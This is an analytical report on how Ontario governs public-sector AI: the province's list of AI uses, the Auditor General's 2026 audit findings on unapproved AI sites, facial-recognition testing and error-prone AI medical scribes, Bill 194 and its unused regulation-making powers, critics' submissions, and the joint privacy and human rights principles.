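The list of AI uses is the part of the Directive that the public can check most easily. In August 2026 the Government of Ontario had three entries on it, all for tools that only government staff use:

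- The OPS Generative AI Assistant, launched in May 2024, writes and summarises text, makes images and searches the web. (OPS stands for the Ontario Public Service, the provincial civil service.)
- REGi, launched in June 2025, finds and counts the requirements in Ontario's nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations, to help officials who want to reduce red tape.
- AI Assistant - Social Assistance, launched in December 2025, is a chatbot that answers questions about policy for more than 10,000 social assistance staff.

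Each entry has nine fields, including the ministry, the launch date, the data the system uses and the role of the human. None covers the risk level, controls, test results or vendor. The first entry does not name its product, but the description and launch date suggest that it is Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

The missing fields matter because, for example, a worker could refuse someone who qualifies if the social assistance chatbot misstates a rule. Under "Human in the loop", the chatbot's entry states only that a person types a prompt and interprets the output, which is true of nearly every chatbot. It doesn't specify whether workers have to check an answer against the policy before acting on it.

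The list is short partly because of its exclusions. The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, the catalogue page for the list, excludes agencies, the broader public sector, systems that follow fixed rules and systems still in development. It also excludes uses that officials consider too sensitive to disclose for reasons such as security, law enforcement or commercial confidentiality. The eight algorithms in the 2021 catalogue are a poor comparison because they included simpler tools such as the COVID self-assessment.

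The August 2026 list may still be incomplete. The Auditor General of Ontario published a table of six key AI systems as of September 2025. One was a chatbot for questions about driver and vehicle transactions, planned for release in December 2025. Another was Microsoft's assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, with a wide release planned for the same month. Neither has its own entry on the list. The releases may have been delayed, or an exclusion may apply. The public can't tell which, because the province doesn't publish the number of uses it withholds.

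### The Auditor General's findings

On 12 May 2026, Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published the first detailed outside review, covering January to November 2025. Her staff interviewed officials, compared Ontario's AI strategy with those of other governments, reviewed security assessments and tested a selection of AI projects from the previous five years against the Directive. They also examined how the province chose AI tools for doctors. Spence concluded that the responsible ministry did not have "consistently effective processes" for adopting AI.

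The most basic problem was that staff used AI outside the approved channels. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of them visited some 400 AI websites. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of these sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe. Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the province had approved, accounted for 6% of use, and other popular sites for 94%. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not whether they uploaded something like a health card. The figures therefore show a risk of leaks, but the audit doesn't report an actual leak through these sites. Still, a directive built around approving projects seems to do little to control which AI websites employees open on their own. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff, or 3%, had taken the province's voluntary course on responsible AI.

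The auditors' clearest findings on a single project concerned the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to confirm people's identities before they use online government services. These may in future include social assistance. In its report on one test, which involved 214 people, the vendor called the group "too small" and not diverse enough. A later test of the system's defence against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch. If the system fails more often for some groups, people in those groups could face delays before a caseworker sees their applications.

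The auditors described this as a breach of the Directive's requirement for representative data. The Directive's public text has no such requirement, only general principles on reliability and discrimination. The wording may come from the Playbook or Workbook. If so, some of the most useful rules are in documents that the ministry can rewrite without going back to the Management Board.

The fifth step of the risk process was also incomplete. The ministry had not yet decided who would track projects after the steering committee endorsed them, or on what timeline. It had not named any uses of AI that it would prohibit either, although the 2024 statute on public-sector AI lets the government ban some by regulation.

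The worst results came from AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell them to health-care providers. It had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the notes. The scribes from 12 approved vendors recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

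Two recordings are a small sample, and doctors are supposed to check the notes. But the vendors produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times before choosing what to submit, so the real error rates may be higher.

The scoring explains how these products were approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, and a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points, with no minimum for any criterion, so a bidder that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still qualify from the remaining 407 points. Eleven of the approved vendors had not submitted an outside security audit or certification. Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe their controls against bias but did not ask for test results.

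The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that about 23,000 staff now used Copilot Chat each month. It also said the identity service would launch in phases, with more diverse testing and in-person alternatives. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and require bias test results in future. It refused to give more weight to security, accuracy and bias, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was already appropriate.

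The auditors have not verified any of these improvements. The legislature's public accounts committee scheduled a closed briefing on the audit for 25 May 2026, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). Spence's office said in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026) that it would follow up in two years.

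## Bill 194 and the power to regulate AI across the public sector

Bill 194 gave the government power to regulate AI in hospitals, school boards, municipalities and children's aid societies, which the Directive does not cover. Its AI sections came into force in January 2025. By July 2026 they still did not bind any hospital or school board, because the government had not made the regulations they depend on.

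Todd McCarthy, the minister of public and business service delivery and procurement, introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. Second reading debate began on 28 May, paused for the summer and ended on 22 October. The legislature's justice committee held hearings on 14 and 15 November. Written submissions closed on 15 November, and members had until 19 November to file amendments. The committee reviewed the bill clause by clause on 21 November. The bill received third reading and royal assent on 25 November, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024), a law-firm bulletin.

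The bill had two schedules. The first created EDSTA, which deals with cyber security, AI and children's digital information. The second amended the privacy law for provincial institutions and imposes duties that apply without further rules. The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) requires an institution to write a privacy assessment before it collects personal information, stating why it needs the information and what legal authority it has. That duty began on 1 July 2025 and would apply to many AI projects, but only to their use of personal data.

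### What the AI sections provide

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that applies fixed criteria probably falls outside this definition, as it does under the Directive, but under the Act the government can add other kinds of system by regulation. Using AI includes using a public website or a contractor-built tool, so buying its software would not exempt a hospital from a future rule.

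The Act sets out these duties:

| Subject | What a public body would have to do | What regulations must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | Provide information about its use of AI | What to publish, when and how, and who is exempt |
| Accountability framework | Develop and implement one | Its form and contents, who is responsible and what records to keep |
| Risk management | Take steps to manage the risks | The steps |
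| Conditions of use | Follow any requirements, such as a limit on purposes | The requirements |
| Prohibited use | Not use AI where a regulation forbids it | The prohibitions |
| Human oversight | Have a person oversee the system, disclose its use and provide further information | How the person oversees it and what to disclose |

Every row also depends on a regulation naming the bodies and circumstances covered. For example, before a hospital has to tell patients about an AI system, the government must name hospitals, specify the circumstances and decide what information they should give. If the government only named hospitals, they would have to take "such steps as may be prescribed" to manage risk, but no steps would be prescribed.

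The Lieutenant Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, can make these regulations. The minister can also set technical standards by regulation. Under the Act, the government "may" use these powers, with no deadline for doing so.

The minister can also issue directives on cyber security and children's technology, and the government does not have to publish them. The minister has no such power for AI, so the government will have to make its AI rules as regulations. It must publish regulations, which is a safeguard against secret rules.

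The Act offers little recourse to a person harmed by an AI system. It has no penalties and creates no right to an explanation or an appeal. It creates no duty of care that a person could sue on, and a breach does not affect the validity of any decision. For example, if a public body ignored a future rule on human oversight and refused someone a service, the breach alone would not undo the refusal.

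### What the critics wanted in the statute

The Law Commission of Ontario (2024) compared the bill with the province's own promises. The Trustworthy AI Framework guaranteed a process for challenging decisions, and the beta principles called for meaningful explanations, but the bill provided for neither. *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* (Burns, 2024) reported on this complaint, which the commission had been making since the summer. The commission called the page and a half of AI sections "too brief" and supplied replacement wording in November.

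Its version would have applied the main AI section to all public sector entities, not just those the cabinet chose to name. Every entity would have had to list each AI system in a public register before using it, and notify people of decisions that AI made or aided and of their right to contest them. An impact assessment would have covered privacy, human rights and procedural fairness. An AI commissioner independent of the government would have overseen the regulatory system and reviewed the law within two years.

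The commission wanted the statute to set minimum requirements that no cabinet could leave out or quietly remove, but it still left the risk categories and the heavier duties for riskier systems to regulations.

The commission also warned that the bill excluded AI in criminal justice and the courts. This seems overstated for the police. EDSTA covers the institutions listed in Ontario's two public-sector privacy laws, which include ministries and municipal police boards, so the cabinet could probably make rules for the Ontario Provincial Police and local forces. EDSTA does not appear to cover the courts. But the commission was right that nothing in the bill required the government to address facial recognition or predictive policing.

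Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, focused on who would enforce the rules. Her *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) objected to a "self-governing model" in which the government would write the rules and oversee compliance itself, with no consequences for breaking them. It asked for a clause confirming the commissioner's existing powers over the bodies the bill covered, and for compulsory public consultation before any regulation was made.

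Kosseim's office accepted that technical rules could go in regulations, but it wanted the principles in a purpose clause in the statute because a preamble does not have the force of law. It pointed out that the federal government had also deferred the substance of its proposed AI law to regulations, and had changed course after heavy criticism.

In *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Kosseim also asked for outright prohibitions and a wider right to complain. Under the amended privacy law, only people whom an institution had notified of a breach would have a right to complain to the commissioner. Someone who discovered a breach independently or thought an institution was collecting too much data would have no such right.

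The Ontario Human Rights Commission's main objection was that the bill mentioned privacy but not human rights. Its paper, *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, cited the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for benefit fraud. The authority's algorithm had singled out people for their ethnicity or dual nationality. About 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

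The Ontario Human Rights Commission wanted the statute to require human rights impact assessments as part of risk management. Its statement on the first day of hearings, *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024), called for a "no-go" zone for some technologies and asked that policing and social assistance be priorities alongside schools, hospitals and children's aid societies.

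### The case for flexibility, and the votes

McCarthy's main argument for a framework statute was that the government can change regulations more quickly than an Act. The minister told the committee that AI and cyber attacks change so fast that the government has to be "nimble and agile". In the transcript, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024), McCarthy also promised to post proposed regulations on a public registry and to involve the privacy commissioner. The minister would answer to the legislature for the results.

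But speed is a poor reason to leave out a ban on discrimination or a right to know that a computer helped decide your case, since both will probably still be needed when the technology changes. Asked twice whether the bill could include a statement on human rights, McCarthy replied that it already built on the province's framework and that "the bill speaks for itself".

Government members argued that such a statement was unnecessary because the Human Rights Code already overrides other Ontario laws. They were right about the law, and any other Act prevails over EDSTA if the two conflict. But the Code mostly helps people after discrimination has happened, whereas an impact assessment would require a public body to look for it beforehand. The Human Rights Commission also pointed out that Ontario had written respect for the Code into its 2019 policing law.

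The committee made two changes to the bill, both proposed by the government. One updated the minister's title and the other excluded the Legislative Assembly from EDSTA. The New Democratic Party, the official opposition, had filed 30 amendments, many based on the privacy commissioner's recommendations. The session record, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024), shows that the committee defeated 27 of these, the party withdrew one, and the chair ruled two out of order.

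The defeated amendments would have added principles for the use of AI, a complaints process, whistleblower protection and a list of prohibited uses. Brian Riddell, speaking for the government side, said that they duplicated existing rules, added to the administrative burden or reduced flexibility. Riddell had a point about the prohibited uses. Along with scraping faces from the internet and social scoring, the list included "automated decision making" without qualification, which would have ruled out even harmless uses.

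Riddell's answer on oversight was much weaker. He said the commissioner's oversight was already "outlined in schedule 1", but that schedule, which became EDSTA, never mentions the commissioner. Kosseim keeps her powers under the privacy laws, but they do not extend to an AI rule that doesn't involve personal information.

The timetable made compromise harder. When Riddell objected that publishing every cyber security directive could help attackers, the opposition's Chris Glover asked whether he could reword his amendment. The clerk said no, because the House's deadline for amendments had passed. An amendment to put human rights in the preamble also failed. The chair ruled that the preamble could change only if changes to the rest of the bill made it necessary, and the committee had just voted those changes down.

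So the bill passed without any of the three bodies' main requests. A week later, Singh (2024) reported in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* that Kosseim thought the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians.

### In force, but without AI regulations

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA into force on 29 January 2025, including the AI provisions in sections 5 to 8. The consolidated statute showed no amendments in June 2026.

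The first regulations took effect on 1 July 2026. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page listed two of them a week later, neither on AI:

- Ontario Regulation 51/26 covers cyber security at most public hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. They must name a contact person, assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents to the province within 72 hours of confirming them.
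- Ontario Regulation 52/26 applies only to school boards. They must give families a plain-language notice when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software.

Under the second, parents will sometimes learn about an AI product, such as a tutoring app that receives their child's data. But the duty arises because the board shares the data, and it does not have to explain what the AI does with the data or test whether the product works.

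These regulations show that the government can use its powers under EDSTA when it wants to. They also weaken its argument that it needed flexibility to keep up with AI, because about 17 months after the AI sections came into force, it had made no rules under them.

### The joint principles of January 2026

On 21 January 2026 the privacy commissioner and the Human Rights Commission published their own guidance for public bodies. Global News reported that they called it "urgent and pressing" because the government was still working on its AI regulations. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses EDSTA's definition of AI and sets out six principles, all of equal importance:

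- Valid and reliable: systems should pass independent tests before use and regular checks afterwards, including checks of how they perform for different communities.
- Safe: institutions should watch for harm to life, health, economic security and the environment, and turn off systems that become unsafe.
- Privacy protective: institutions need clear legal authority to use personal data and should use no more than necessary. People should be able to choose a human decision-maker over a high-risk automated process.
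- Human rights affirming: institutions should look for discrimination and correct it, and should not use AI to target people who take part in social movements.
- Transparent: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and institutions should be able to explain how and why it produced a result.
- Accountable: someone should have responsibility for pausing a faulty system, affected groups should be able to challenge decisions, and an independent body should be able to order corrections.

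The principles are not law. The two bodies "strongly encourage" institutions to adopt them, but cannot punish anyone simply for declining. However, both bodies will use the principles to assess whether an institution's use of AI is consistent with its privacy and human rights obligations, so a hospital that ignored them might find it harder to defend itself in a privacy investigation.

The principles also go further than the Directive does on safety, as the two bodies pointed out in their letter to the head of the civil service. The differences on redress are at least as large, because the principles call for outside enforcement, a right to opt out and a way to challenge decisions, all of which the Directive lacks.

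### A hospital with a predictive model

An Ontario hospital might buy software that predicts which patients will need the most help after they go home, and have nurses phone those with the highest scores first. The Human Rights Commission described a similar system in the United States, which was trained on records showing that hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The software rated the Black patients as healthier, so they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same care.

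The Directive does not apply to the Ontario hospital. EDSTA covers hospitals, and the software clearly meets its definition of an AI system. But without a regulation naming hospitals and this kind of use, EDSTA does not require the hospital to tell patients about the software, assess its risks or have a person oversee it.

Under the cyber security regulation, if criminals lock the hospital's computers, the hospital must report a critical incident to the province within 72 hours of confirming it. But no rule under EDSTA requires the hospital to look for or report the problem if the software underrates Black patients for years.

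Health privacy law still governs the patient records that the software uses, and the Human Rights Code still forbids discrimination in health care. But a patient who never gets a call has little reason to suspect discrimination, and EDSTA doesn't require anyone to tell her that a score decided whom the nurses phoned.

A hospital that followed the joint principles would test the software on different groups of patients before using it, tell patients about it and put someone in charge of switching it off. Many hospitals may do some of this anyway. The cabinet could make the tests on different groups compulsory with a regulation that named hospitals and covered software used to set priorities for care. If a hospital then broke the rule, the patient would still have to seek a remedy under the Human Rights Code or another law, because EDSTA doesn't provide one.
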